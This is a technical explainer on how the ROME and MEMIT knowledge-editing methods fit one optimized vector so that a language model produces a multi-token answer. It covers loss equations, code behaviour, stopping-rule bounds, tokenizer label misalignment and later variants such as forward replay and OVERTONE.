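# How one optimized vector encodes a multi-token answer in ROME and MEMIT edits

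## Tokens, facts and the single vector that ROME and MEMIT write

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained language model while leaving the rest of its knowledge alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the idea to thousands of facts at once. Both methods condense each new fact into one vector, a list of numbers, and then adjust some of the model's weights so that the model computes that vector when it reads the name of the thing the fact is about.

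*Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of United States is" with the new answer "Donald Trump". A language model generates text one token at a time, and this answer has at least two tokens. If the subject is "United States", ROME or MEMIT would write its vector at "States", before the answer begins, and would write nothing further after the model produces "Donald". It is not obvious how one vector at one earlier position could make the model produce both words in the right order. The vector may only have to produce "Donald", since a model that has just generated that word in a sentence about the presidency would probably continue with "Trump" with little further influence from the edit.

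### Tokens and next-token prediction

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and predicts. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words and names are often split into several. In Meng and colleagues' running example, the Space Needle in Seattle, "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le". *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) gives the example of "trance", which splits into "tr" and "ance". An answer can therefore have several tokens because it has several words or because the tokenizer splits a single word, and the same answer can be one token for one model and two for another.

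The models that ROME and MEMIT edit are autoregressive. Given a sequence of tokens, such a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Call the prompt x and the target, meaning the new answer the edit should produce, y1 to ym. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole answer as a product of next-token probabilities, or, in logarithms, as a sum:

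log P(y1, …, ym | x) = log P(y1 | x) + log P(y2 | x, y1) + … + log P(ym | x, y1, …, ym−1)

The per-token loss is each term with its sign reversed. Suppose the model gives "Donald" a probability of 0.5 after the prompt, and "Trump" a probability of 0.9 after the prompt plus "Donald". The full answer then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for the first token and 0.11 for the second, for a total of 0.80.

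Each term in that sum is conditioned on the correct earlier answer tokens. Feeding the model these tokens, whatever it would have produced itself, is called teacher forcing. Ordinary use relies on free generation, in which the model picks a token, appends it to its own input, and repeats until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A wrong first token then stays in the input for every later step.

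Free generation and teacher forcing can give different results when an edit only partly works. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model complete "The president of United States is" with "Donald Trump", but the model still prefers "Joe" as the next token. Free generation will very likely produce "Joe Biden", so the edit fails. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator puts "Donald" in the input anyway, and the model may well predict "Trump" next, in which case the edit is scored as getting one token out of two right. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) use this kind of score for their main results, reporting the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly under teacher forcing, and they test free generation separately. ROME and MEMIT also use teacher forcing when they fit the vector. They place the target answer after the prompt and compute the loss for each answer token given the correct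 tokens before it.

### What the model computes at each position

A transformer, the architecture of all these models, keeps a vector called a hidden state at every token position and updates it layer by layer. With h for the hidden state at one position and l for the layer, the update is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The term a(l) comes from attention, which mixes in information from the hidden states at this and earlier positions. The term m(l) comes from an MLP, a two-layer network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

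In the example, the model predicts "Donald" from the hidden state at "is" and "Trump" from the hidden state at "Donald". The edit writes its vector at "States", and the vector can affect either prediction only because attention in later layers carries information from "States" to later positions.

In an autoregressive model, tokens cannot attend to later tokens. Park and Jo point out that the hidden state at the last subject token (the final token of the name of the thing the fact is about) is therefore identical whether or not the answer follows it. For example, appending "Donald" does not change the vector at "States". The model has the same vector available when it predicts the first and second answer tokens, so any difference between the two predictions must come from the tokens after the subject, which now include the first answer token.

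### Why the edit goes at the last subject token

The location comes from causal tracing, an experiment Meng and colleagues ran on the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL using 1,000 factual statements. They first ran the model normally on each statement. Then they added random noise to the input vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring a single hidden state to its value from the normal run, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

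Restoring a late-layer state at the end of the prompt had a large effect, as expected, because the prediction is computed from that position. The new finding was a second site in the middle layers at the last subject token, where restoring one state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. When MLP and attention contributions were restored separately, over windows of ten layers, the MLPs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. This is why ROME and MEMIT edit MLP weights.

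The appendices to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* show a similar pattern in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with some exceptions. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi". More recently, Park and Jo tried editing at several token positions in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and the last subject token again worked best.

Causal tracing measured the score of the correct object token, which is a single next-token prediction. The results give a reason to write at the end of the subject's name, but the method did not test whether a vector written there can also produce the second or third token of an answer.

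### An edit in three steps

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a linear associative memory. Multiplying W by one vector, the key, returns another, the value. The key identifies the subject, and the value encodes the information the model retrieves about it. Editing a fact then means making an existing key return a new value. In their example, the edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris.

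To find the key vector, the method runs the model on short texts that begin with different, randomly generated words and end with the subject's name. It records the MLP activation after the nonlinearity at the last subject token of each text, then averages these activations to get the key. The openings vary because the activation depends on the text before the name. Using these openings raised ROME's overall score modestly, from 86.1 to 89.2.

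ROME and MEMIT both use gradient descent to find the value vector while the model's weights stay frozen. They substitute a trial vector at the last subject token, run the rest of the model's computation, and measure the loss on the target. If the target has several tokens, the loss covers all of them. Gradient descent then adjusts the trial vector until the model assigns the target a high probability. In ROME, the vector replaces the output of one MLP, at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. In MEMIT, it replaces the whole hidden state at that position, and gradient descent optimizes the delta, which is the difference between the new hidden state and the old one.

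**Changing the weights.** ROME now needs a new matrix Ŵ that returns the value v\* for the key k\* and disturbs other stored associations as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*, because the denominator cancels and so do the two Wk\* terms. The matrix C, estimated from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text, summarizes which keys the layer normally receives. Its inverse steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

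MEMIT has to fit many facts into the same weights, so it drops the exact constraint. Meng and colleagues minimize the total squared error over old and new associations, so the edited model reproduces each value vector only approximately. They also spread each edit over several MLP layers, numbers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Each layer in turn adds the remaining part of the delta divided by the number of layers left, so layer 3 adds a sixth, layer 4 adds a fifth of the remainder, and layer 8 adds all that is left. The layers still share one target vector per fact, at one token position.

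The answer's tokens enter this procedure only while gradient descent is fitting the value vector. The key depends only on the subject's name, and the final step uses linear algebra to compute the weight change from the finished key and value vectors. The weight change therefore has no separate parts for "Donald" and "Trump". If an edit stores anything about the second word, that information is in the value vector, mixed with whatever produces the first.

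### How many answers have more than one token

How often this matters depends heavily on the dataset. Researchers mostly test ROME and MEMIT on ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE is a question-answering collection, which Meng and colleagues used in the MEMIT paper to insert 10,000 real-world facts. CounterFact, released with ROME, consists of deliberately false statements, so that an edited model cannot score well from what it learned before the edit. Jeong and colleagues drew 3,000 edits from each dataset and counted the multi-token targets, with the same result for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Park and Jo counted 20,877 CounterFact targets under several tokenizers, including that of LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. They did the same for KAMEL, a set of Wikidata facts whose answers vary widely in length.

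| Dataset | Tokenizer | Targets counted | More than one token | Share | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, sample | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | 3,000 | 2,313 | 77.1% | Jeong and colleagues |
| CounterFact, sample | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | 3,000 | 40 | 1.3% | Jeong and colleagues |
| CounterFact | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | 20,877 | 343 | 1.6% | Park and Jo |
| CounterFact | LLaDA | 20,877 | 435 | 2.1% | Park and Jo |
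| KAMEL | Llama 3 | 53,287 | 44,601 | 83.7% | Park and Jo |

About 77% of the ZsRE answers pose the "Donald Trump" problem, compared with under 2% of the CounterFact answers. The way Meng and colleagues built CounterFact probably explains part of this gap. They took their facts from an existing collection, ParaRel, and drew each false answer by weighted sampling from the objects ParaRel lists for the same relation. For relations such as the city a building stands in or the sport a person plays, those objects tend to be familiar words, which tokenizers leave whole. The counts in the table are for newer models than GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on which the two methods were first tried. The older tokenizer would shift the counts somewhat, but the large gap would very likely remain.

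A high average score on CounterFact is thus almost no evidence about longer answers. Park and Jo examined a set of 500 CounterFact edits in which 13 had two-token targets under the Llama 3 tokenizer. A method could fail on all 13 and still score 97%. The full dataset contains no target longer than two tokens under the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 tokenizers, so results for three or more tokens must come from other datasets, such as KAMEL, where about 41% of targets have at least four tokens under the Llama 3 tokenizer.

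## Computing the vector for an answer of several tokens

ROME and MEMIT both find the value vector by minimizing a loss. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ROME's value vector v\* is the vector z that gives the lowest value of

L(z) = (1/N) Σj −log P[o\* | xj + p ; G(v := z)] + D( P[x | p′ ; G(v′ := z)] ‖ P[x | p′ ; G] )

G is the language model, and v is the vector its MLP normally outputs at the last subject token in the edited layer. G(v := z) is the same model with that output overwritten by z. The prompt is p, for example "The president of United States is", and o\* is the target. Each xj is a random opening of a few tokens, placed before the prompt so that the vector works in more than one context. The first term is the negative log-probability of the whole target, averaged over the N openings.

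D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are equal. Here it compares the model's predictions with and without z for the next token x in a second prompt, p′, of the form "United States is a". The vector v′ is the MLP output at the last subject token of that prompt. This term penalizes a z that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is.

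In MEMIT, Meng and colleagues optimize a change to the hidden state:

zi = hi + argmin over δi of (1/N) Σj −log P[oi | xj ⊕ p(si, ri) ; G(hi += δi)]

Fact i in the batch has a subject si, a relation ri and a new answer oi. The prompt p(si, ri) states the subject and the relation, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The hidden state at the last subject token in the last edited layer, which is layer 8 in GPT-J, is hi. The "+=" means that the model adds the delta, δi, to hi and continues its computation from the sum. This sum is the value vector zi.

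This equation has no KL term, but MEMIT's code apparently includes one. *Suggestions for PMET Method on Llama* (Lut-hub, 2024), a GitHub issue, shows the loss at each step of a MEMIT edit to Llama 2. After one update, the total loss was 4.531, the sum of 4.399, 0.099 and 0.033. ROME's code prints its loss in the same format, where the three parts are the target loss, the KL term and a penalty on the size of the delta.

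### From the equation to the code

In both equations the target is a single symbol, but the code has to handle its tokens one by one. The public ROME code appends every target token except the last to the prompt, since the model has nothing left to predict after the last one. For the target "Donald Trump", which has m = 2 tokens, the input becomes "The president of United States is Donald", and the code attaches the target tokens as labels to the last m positions.

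| Position | Input token | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The, president, of, United | none |
| 5 | States (the code adds the delta here) | none |
| 6 | is | Donald |
| 7 | Donald | Trump |

The code builds one such sequence for every opening, adds the short KL prompt, and runs the whole batch through the model in one forward pass. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports 50 openings of 2 to 10 tokens each, while the GPT-J settings that Meng and colleagues list for ROME have 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Because a transformer produces a next-token distribution at every position, a ten-token answer needs only nine more input tokens than a one-token answer.

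During the pass, the code adds the delta, which starts at zero, to the MLP output only at the last subject token of each sequence. The equation puts the same z into every context, but in the code the sum varies slightly between contexts because the openings change the MLP output. To get the final value vector, the code adds the finished delta to the original MLP output from the first sequence in the batch.

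The code then takes the log-probability of each label at that label's position. It sums these over the target's tokens, negates the sum, divides by m, and averages over the openings.

The code adds two penalties to this loss. The first is the KL term multiplied by a factor (0.0625 for GPT-J). The code takes the two distributions at the last subject token, so it compares predictions for the word right after "United States", and the later words "is a" cannot affect them. The second is weight decay, a constant (0.5 for GPT-J) times the length of the delta divided by the squared length of the original vector. Neither penalty involves the answer's tokens, so both have the same form however long the answer is.

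If the total loss is below 0.05, the code stops and keeps the current delta. Otherwise it computes the gradient and updates the delta with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each number in the vector. On GPT-J, both methods use a learning rate of 0.5, with a limit of 20 iterations for ROME and 25 for MEMIT. The ROME code only evaluates the loss in the last iteration, so it makes at most 19 updates.

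After each update, if the delta is longer than a fixed multiple of the original vector's length, the code shrinks it to that limit without changing its direction. For MEMIT, the limit is 0.75 times the hidden state's length in GPT-J and 0.3 times in GPT-NeoX. The limit does not increase with the number of tokens in the answer, so the delta for a longer answer has to encode more tokens within the same limit.

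That limit can take effect almost immediately. In the MEMIT run that Lut-hub printed, the weight-decay part of the loss was 0.033 after each of the first three updates. Because the original vector is fixed, this part depends only on the delta's length, so the delta had probably reached its maximum length on the first update. Adam's first step changes nearly every number in the vector by about the learning rate. For a vector of 4,096 numbers and a learning rate of 0.5, the step has a length of about 32, which could easily exceed the limit. After reaching the limit, the optimizer could still change the delta's direction but could not make it longer.

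### How every answer token reaches the same delta

The label "Trump" is at position 7, where the input token is "Donald", two positions after the delta. In the layers above the edit, attention at position 7 reads from the hidden state at "States", which now contains the delta. The delta can change both how strongly later positions attend to "States" and what information they take from it. It can also affect position 7 indirectly, when "is" attends to "States" in one layer and "Donald" attends to "is" in a later one.

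Backpropagation, which computes the gradient, follows these routes in reverse. The gradient of the loss on "Trump" starts at position 7, passes back through the attention layers to "States", and reaches the delta. The gradient of the loss on "Donald" starts at position 6 and cannot pass through position 7, because position 7 comes later in the text.

Each answer token thus produces its own gradient for the same vector, and Adam receives only their average. If raising one coordinate makes "Donald" more likely but "Trump" less likely, the two gradients partly cancel in that coordinate. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the average.

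Teacher forcing makes "Donald" the input at position 7 at every optimization step. If the unedited model already predicts "Trump" next, the loss on that token starts low, so the vector needs to encode little about it.

### Sum, average and the stopping rule

By the chain rule, −log P[o\*] in the papers' equations is the sum of the per-token losses. The code divides that sum by m, the number of tokens in the answer, which reduces the weight of the target loss relative to the two penalties. For a ten-token answer, the target loss has a tenth of the weight relative to the KL term that it has in the equations, so the penalties constrain the vector more than the equations suggest. Without the penalties, the division would make little difference for a given answer, because it doesn't move the minimum of the target loss and Adam largely cancels changes in the overall scale of the loss.

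The division also affects the probability that the code prints at each step. The code labels this number "avg prob of" followed by the target, but for a target of several tokens it is a per-token geometric mean. In the earlier example, where the whole two-token answer has probability 0.45, the code would print 0.67, the square root of 0.45, for a single context.

For the stopping rule, the difference grows with the answer's length. Because the penalties cannot be negative, a total loss below 0.05 means that the average per-token loss is also below 0.05, so the sum over the answer's m tokens is below 0.05m. If the model predicts every token after the first with certainty, the whole sum comes from the first token, whose probability is then only guaranteed to exceed exp(−0.05m).

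| Tokens in the target (m) | Largest total loss at stopping | Lowest probability of y1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The same figures are lower bounds on the probability of the complete answer, however the loss is divided among its tokens. For a ten-token answer, the model might give the correct first token a probability of 0.61. Greedy decoding would still choose that token, but random sampling would choose a different one about 39% of the time. From 14 tokens on, the bound is below one half, so the rule no longer ensures that y1 is the most probable token. If the code summed the token losses instead of averaging them, the same threshold would guarantee a probability of at least 0.95 at any length. Dividing the threshold by m would have the same effect on this bound.

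These probabilities are geometric means over the openings, so they guarantee less about any single context. With 20 contexts, all the remaining loss could in principle come from one of them. The first token's probability in that context could then be as low as exp(−m), which is 0.37 for a one-token answer and 0.02 for a four-token answer. This seems unlikely, but the average gives no extra weight to the context without an opening, which is the closest to ordinary use.

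The penalties raise the guaranteed probability, because they also count toward the 0.05 threshold. In Lut-hub's run, weight decay alone accounted for 0.033, which would leave 0.017 for the target and KL terms together if MEMIT's code uses ROME's threshold. A ten-token answer would then have a guaranteed probability of about 0.84 instead of 0.61. But the KL term was still 0.24 after three updates, nearly five times the whole threshold, and would have to fall a long way before the stopping rule could apply. An edit that runs out of steps first keeps the delta it has reached, with no guaranteed probability.

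### A loss that reads only one position

A loss can cover several target tokens without giving each its own position. Researchers often compare ROME and MEMIT with FT-L, a baseline from the ROME paper that fine-tunes the MLP weights of one layer and limits how much each weight can change. Its stated loss is the usual −log P[o\* | x], but the code reportedly runs the model on the prompt alone and scores every target token against the single distribution at the prompt's last position.

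In the example, such a loss would train the model to predict both "Donald" and "Trump" immediately after "is". The probabilities must add up to one, so the average loss is lowest when each word gets 0.5. That minimum is log 2, or about 0.69, and for m different tokens it is log m. The loss therefore can't reach the baseline's stopping threshold of 0.03 for any answer of two or more different tokens. Training would also make "Trump" more likely as the first word, and it would not train the model to predict what follows "Donald".

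The published evidence on this point is indirect. EasyEdit, the public library Lut-hub used for the edits above, added a variant called FT-M in March 2024. FT-M trains one MLP layer with a cross-entropy loss on the target answer and leaves the original text out of the loss. The library's maintainers report that it outperforms ROME's FT-L, which is the expected result if FT-L has the flaw described.

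FT-L's scores are inconclusive. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports 92.3% for FT-L on ZsRE, against 99.8% for ROME. FT-L's score seems high for a loss that cannot specify the order of two words. But a model trained with this loss could still do fairly well, because before training it probably assigns a higher probability to "Donald" than to "Trump" after "is", and a short training run that raises both probabilities may not reverse that order.

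The two kinds of loss are identical when the target is one token, so the choice of loss would make little difference on CounterFact but could matter a good deal on ZsRE. If the report about FT-L is right, part of ROME's lead on multi-token answers comes from a better loss and has little to do with where or how ROME edits the weights.

### When labels and input fall out of step

ROME's code gives every target token its own position. It decodes y1 to ym−1 back into text, joins that text to the prompt, and runs the tokenizer over the combined string. The labels are still the tokens from when the target was first tokenized on its own, and the code places them by counting back m positions from the end of the input. This is fragile because the labels match their positions only if the tokenizer splits the target the same way in the joined text as it did on its own.

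Suppose the prompt has six tokens and the target has three. The input is the prompt followed by the text of the first two target tokens, so it should have eight tokens, with labels at positions 6, 7 and 8. If the tokenizer splits the appended text into three tokens instead of two, the input has nine tokens and the labels move to positions 7, 8 and 9. The model then has to predict y1 after reading the beginning of the answer, and position 6, where it should predict y1, has no label. If the appended text becomes one token, the labels move to positions 5, 6 and 7, and the model has to predict y1 one token before the end of the prompt. The code raises no error in either case, and the optimizer fits the misplaced labels.

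A likely cause is that some tokenizers drop a leading space when they decode, so "is" and "Donald" become "isDonald", which splits into different tokens. A tokenizer may also split a character outside the basic Latin alphabet across two tokens. Decoding only the first then produces a replacement symbol, which the model receives in place of the real token. The number of tokens may stay the same, so checking only the length would miss the error.

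Lut-hub found a related fault in the code for PMET, a variant of MEMIT. The edit was meant to change the answer to "What is the native language of Christiane Cohendy?" to "German". Llama's tokenizer automatically put a start-of-text marker before the target, and PMET's code treated this marker as the first answer token. As a result, the input had the marker after the question mark, and the model had to predict "German" after the marker.

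The loss started at 11.09 in PMET's code, compared with 6.46 in MEMIT's, which removes such a marker. Both values are from before the first update, when the delta is still zero, so the gap very likely comes from the faulty input and labels, not from a difference between the methods. After three updates, the target loss was 7.54 in PMET and 2.67 in MEMIT.

A maintainer of the library replied that they would tokenize targets without special markers throughout. A later version of the ROME code does this, but it still decodes the target and tokenizes it again. Joining the token sequences instead of the text would remove the problem. An easier safeguard is to check before optimizing that the last m−1 input tokens are exactly y1 to ym−1. The splitting problem doesn't affect one-token targets, because the code appends nothing to the prompt for them, so a test on CounterFact would rarely reveal it.

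### Optimizing the vector at an earlier layer

More recent methods have kept the objective but changed other parts of the procedure. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the prevailing approach with a three-token answer, y1 to y3. The loss covers all three tokens, and only one hidden state is free to change. The paper's own method keeps this setup but places that hidden state at a different layer than MEMIT does.

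MEMIT optimizes the state in the last edited layer, then edits each earlier layer to supply a share of the change. This assumes that a change made at an earlier layer causes a change in roughly the same direction at the last one. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8. They measured the cosine similarity between the change made at a layer and the change it caused at layer 8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means the two are unrelated. The similarity was 0.34 for layer 4, rising to 0.72 for layer 7.

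Much of the effect of editing the early layers is therefore lost. After MEMIT had edited layer 4, 96% of the distance to the intended vector at layer 8 remained, and 36% remained after it had edited all five layers. The stopping rule checks the answer's probabilities using the vector that gradient descent found. The edited weights produce a vector that doesn't fully reach it, so the actual probabilities may be lower.

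Forward replay optimizes the hidden state at layer 4 instead. It then runs the model forward from the optimized state and uses the resulting hidden states at the same token in layers 5 to 8 as the targets for those layers. The targets are consistent with one another because the model computed them all from the optimized state. The extra computation is a pass through four layers. After the last edited layer, only 3% of the distance to the target remained.

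Running gradient descent separately at each layer would take much more computation, and the resulting vectors might not be compatible. As Liu and colleagues point out, many different vectors can achieve the same cross-entropy. These vectors can also differ in how they split the loss between answer tokens. A vector that leaves a loss of 0.05 on each of two tokens has the same average loss as one that leaves 0.10 on the first and zero on the second, and no part of the objective depends on how the loss is split.

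The gains are large on some models. With 2,000 ZsRE edits in one batch, exact-match accuracy in free generation rose from 82.0% to 93.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 65.8% to 84.6% on GPT-2 XL. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already reached 98.1%, accuracy rose only to 98.8%. Both methods use the same loss over the answer tokens, so most of the improvement probably comes from weights that reproduce the optimized vector more accurately. Moving the vector to layer 4 may also help a little, because attention in four more layers can then carry it to the answer positions.

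The same replacement also works in three later methods, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit, which mainly change how the vector is written into the weights. With it, for instance, AlphaEdit's accuracy on ZsRE rose from 77.8% to 90.5% for the Llama model.

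## Why the loss sits mostly on the first tokens of the answer

Gradient descent starts with a delta of zero, so the starting loss of an edit depends only on the unedited model, the prompt and the target. One forward pass gives the loss for every target token. ROME's code runs this pass in its first iteration but prints only an average over the tokens. Printing the log-probability of each target token before the code sums them shows how much each token contributes to the loss.

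Take two targets of three tokens each. The token splits and probabilities here are illustrative, and each probability assumes the correct tokens before it.

| Target | Token | Probability | Loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahatma Gandhi | Mah | 0.001 | 6.91 | 98% |
| | atma | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2% |
| | Gandhi | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 1% |
| New Hampshire | New | 0.01 | 4.61 | 60% |
| | Hamp | 0.05 | 3.00 | 39% |
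| | shire | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1% |

The totals are close, at 7.02 and 7.71, so ROME's code would print similar average losses, 2.34 for the first target and 2.57 for the second. But the model can already finish "Mahatma Gandhi" once it has "Mah", so the vector only has to produce that token. Many words can follow "New", including "York", "Jersey" and "Zealand", so for "New Hampshire" the vector also has to affect the choice after "New".

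Most edits probably resemble the Gandhi example. An edit usually contradicts something the model has learned, and the contradiction appears at the first token where the new answer departs from the expected one. After that, the correct earlier tokens narrow down what can follow. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes Lionel Messi's birthplace from Rosario to "Milan, Italy". Once "Milan" is in the input, "Italy" becomes more likely, but the model's learned associations with Messi still favour "Argentina". "Italy" therefore has some loss at the start of optimization, though probably much less than "Milan".

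Some of the first token's loss may be unrelated to the fact. ZsRE prompts are questions, and a model may not start its reply with the answer. In an example from *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), an edited GPT-2 XL continues a question about a continent with "The answer is that it is a city in the". A target that starts with the continent's name would have a high first-token loss there even if the model had stored that fact. This can be checked by measuring the loss on the old answer's first token at the same position. If "Donald" has a probability of 0.001 and the old answer's "Joe" has 0.01, their losses are 6.9 and 4.6, and most of the loss on "Donald" reflects the form of the reply.

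### From the loss to the gradient

The optimizer responds to the gradient, which can divide between tokens differently from the loss. Let zᵢ be the logits at the position that predicts yᵢ, meaning the scores, one per vocabulary token, that the model converts into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, giving a vector of probabilities pᵢ. The loss on yᵢ is then

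ℓᵢ = −log pᵢ[yᵢ] = −zᵢ[yᵢ] + log Σᵥ exp(zᵢ[v])

Differentiating the second term with respect to one logit zᵢ[v] gives pᵢ[v]. The first term subtracts 1 when v is the target token and contributes nothing otherwise. Written for all logits at once,

∂ℓᵢ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − e(yᵢ)

where e(yᵢ) is a vector with a 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else. To get from the logits back to the delta, let Jᵢ be the Jacobian ∂zᵢ/∂δ. This matrix has a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each number in the delta, and its entries give the effect of a small change in that number on that token's logit. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the average loss over the m target tokens:

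∇L(δ) = (1/m) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ (pᵢ − e(yᵢ))

This is for one context. The code also averages over the random openings and adds the gradients of the two penalties.

The error vector pᵢ − e(yᵢ) shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the correct token. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, uses the same derivative and adds up the absolute values of its entries to get 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct token. This sum is almost 2 at p = 0.001 and 0.02 at p = 0.99.

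In the Gandhi example, the three sums are 2.00, 0.20 and 0.02, so "Mah" has 90% of the total error, compared with 98% of the loss. For "New Hampshire", the sums are 1.98, 1.90 and 0.20. "New" and "Hamp" have nearly equal shares of the error, 49% and 47%, but 60% and 39% of the loss.

The two measures differ because the loss grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, while the error vector does not. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) shows this by writing the loss as log(1 + exp(−u)), where u is the correct token's margin, its logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. The slope has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(u)), which equals 1 − p, where p is the correct token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore has more than twice the loss of one with 0.05, but its slope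 is only about 5% steeper.

The same factor appears in other kinds of training. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives it for reinforcement learning. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) computed gradient norms for 1.18 million tokens from a run that trained one model to imitate another, and found that low-probability tokens accounted for a larger share of the total. These gradients are taken with respect to the logits, so their norms leave out the effect of Jᵢ.

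*ProFit* (2026), a fine-tuning paper, proves that a token's gradient is at least γ(1 − p) in length, where γ is a positive constant, so an improbable token always gets a substantial gradient. The proof assumes that the Jacobian has full row rank, meaning that some small change in the trained parameters could produce any desired small change in the logits. This is possible with billions of parameters but not with a single delta. In GPT-2 XL, the edit's Jacobian Jᵢ has 50,257 rows and only 1,600 columns, so its rank cannot exceed 1,600. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover edits, and a token with a high loss could in principle receive almost no gradient, for example if attention at its position takes very little from the last subject token.

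Each token's contribution to the delta's gradient does have an upper bound. The error vector's Euclidean length is at most √2(1 − p), and multiplying by Jᵢᵀ can stretch it by at most a factor of Jᵢ's largest singular value. A token whose probability p is already near 1 therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, unless its position is extremely sensitive to the delta.

These contributions change during optimization. Once "Mah" reaches a probability of 0.9, its error is as large as that of "atma", and the updates act on both. If the other two probabilities stayed fixed and there were no penalties, ROME's stopping rule would require "Mah" to reach about 0.97. The later tokens also contribute more if the delta lowers their probabilities. For example, a change that produces "Mah" but lowers the probability of "atma" to 0.3 raises the error on "atma" from 0.2 to 1.4, and the next updates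 will partly go toward raising that probability again.

### Heterogeneous token overfitting

In their 2025 paper *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, Liu and colleagues measured the loss of each target token in LLaMA 2 7B before any edit. They found that only some tokens, such as those at the beginning, had large losses, and that the model already predicted many of the others well. The paper plots these losses but does not give the first token's share of the total.

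They then tracked the model's loss while fine-tuning it on single facts with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights. The loss on rephrased versions of the edited question kept falling. The loss on questions that require reasoning from the new fact, such as who the first lady is after an edit to the president, fell at first and then rose well above its starting value.

To see which tokens the training had pushed too far, they defined an underfitting degree. For one answer position, it is

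UDᵢ = log π₀(ŷᵢ) − log π(yᵢ)

where π₀ is the unedited model, ŷᵢ is the token that model generated by greedy decoding, and π is the model at the current training step. A negative value means the model is now more confident in the new token than it originally was in its own. Suppose the unedited model gave "Joe" a probability of 0.8. When "Donald" reaches 0.6, its underfitting degree is 0.29, and at 0.99 it is −0.21, which counts as overfitting.

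When half the tokens had become overfitted during training, the values varied widely between tokens. Liu and colleagues call this heterogeneous token overfitting and attribute it to a loss that trains all tokens without regard to how well the model already predicts them. Under the gradient formula, a token near probability 1 has almost no gradient of its own, but it can still become overfitted because its value starts close to zero. If "Trump" begins at 0.9 and the unedited model gave "Biden" 0.95, a small rise in the probability of "Trump" is enough to make the value negative, and updates made for "Donald" could easily cause that rise.

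**The OVERTONE loss.** Their remedy replaces the usual training target, which puts all the probability on yᵢ, with a softer one for each token:

L = Σᵢ max( D(πtarᵢ ‖ πᵢ), ε )

D is the KL divergence, πᵢ is the model's current prediction, and πtarᵢ is the new target distribution. The target puts weight λ on the correct token yᵢ and weight 1 − λ on a filtered copy of the model's own prediction. The filter removes tokens whose logits are more than n standard deviations below the highest logit. If the mixture would not make yᵢ the most probable token, the method uses the ordinary target instead. The maximum with ε stops training on a token once its divergence falls below ε.

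Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for every method. With that value, yᵢ is the most probable token in the mixture only if no other token's probability exceeds its own by about 0.11 or more in the filtered prediction. A first token that starts at a probability of 0.001 therefore trains on the ordinary target until it is almost as probable as the old answer, while a later token that the model already predicts gets the softer target from the start. Where the filter leaves only yᵢ, the mixture is the same as the ordinary target, and training on that token stops at a probability of exp(−ε), which is 0.95 for ε = 0.05, the value in most of their experiments. ROME applies the same 0.05 threshold to the average loss over all tokens plus the penalties.

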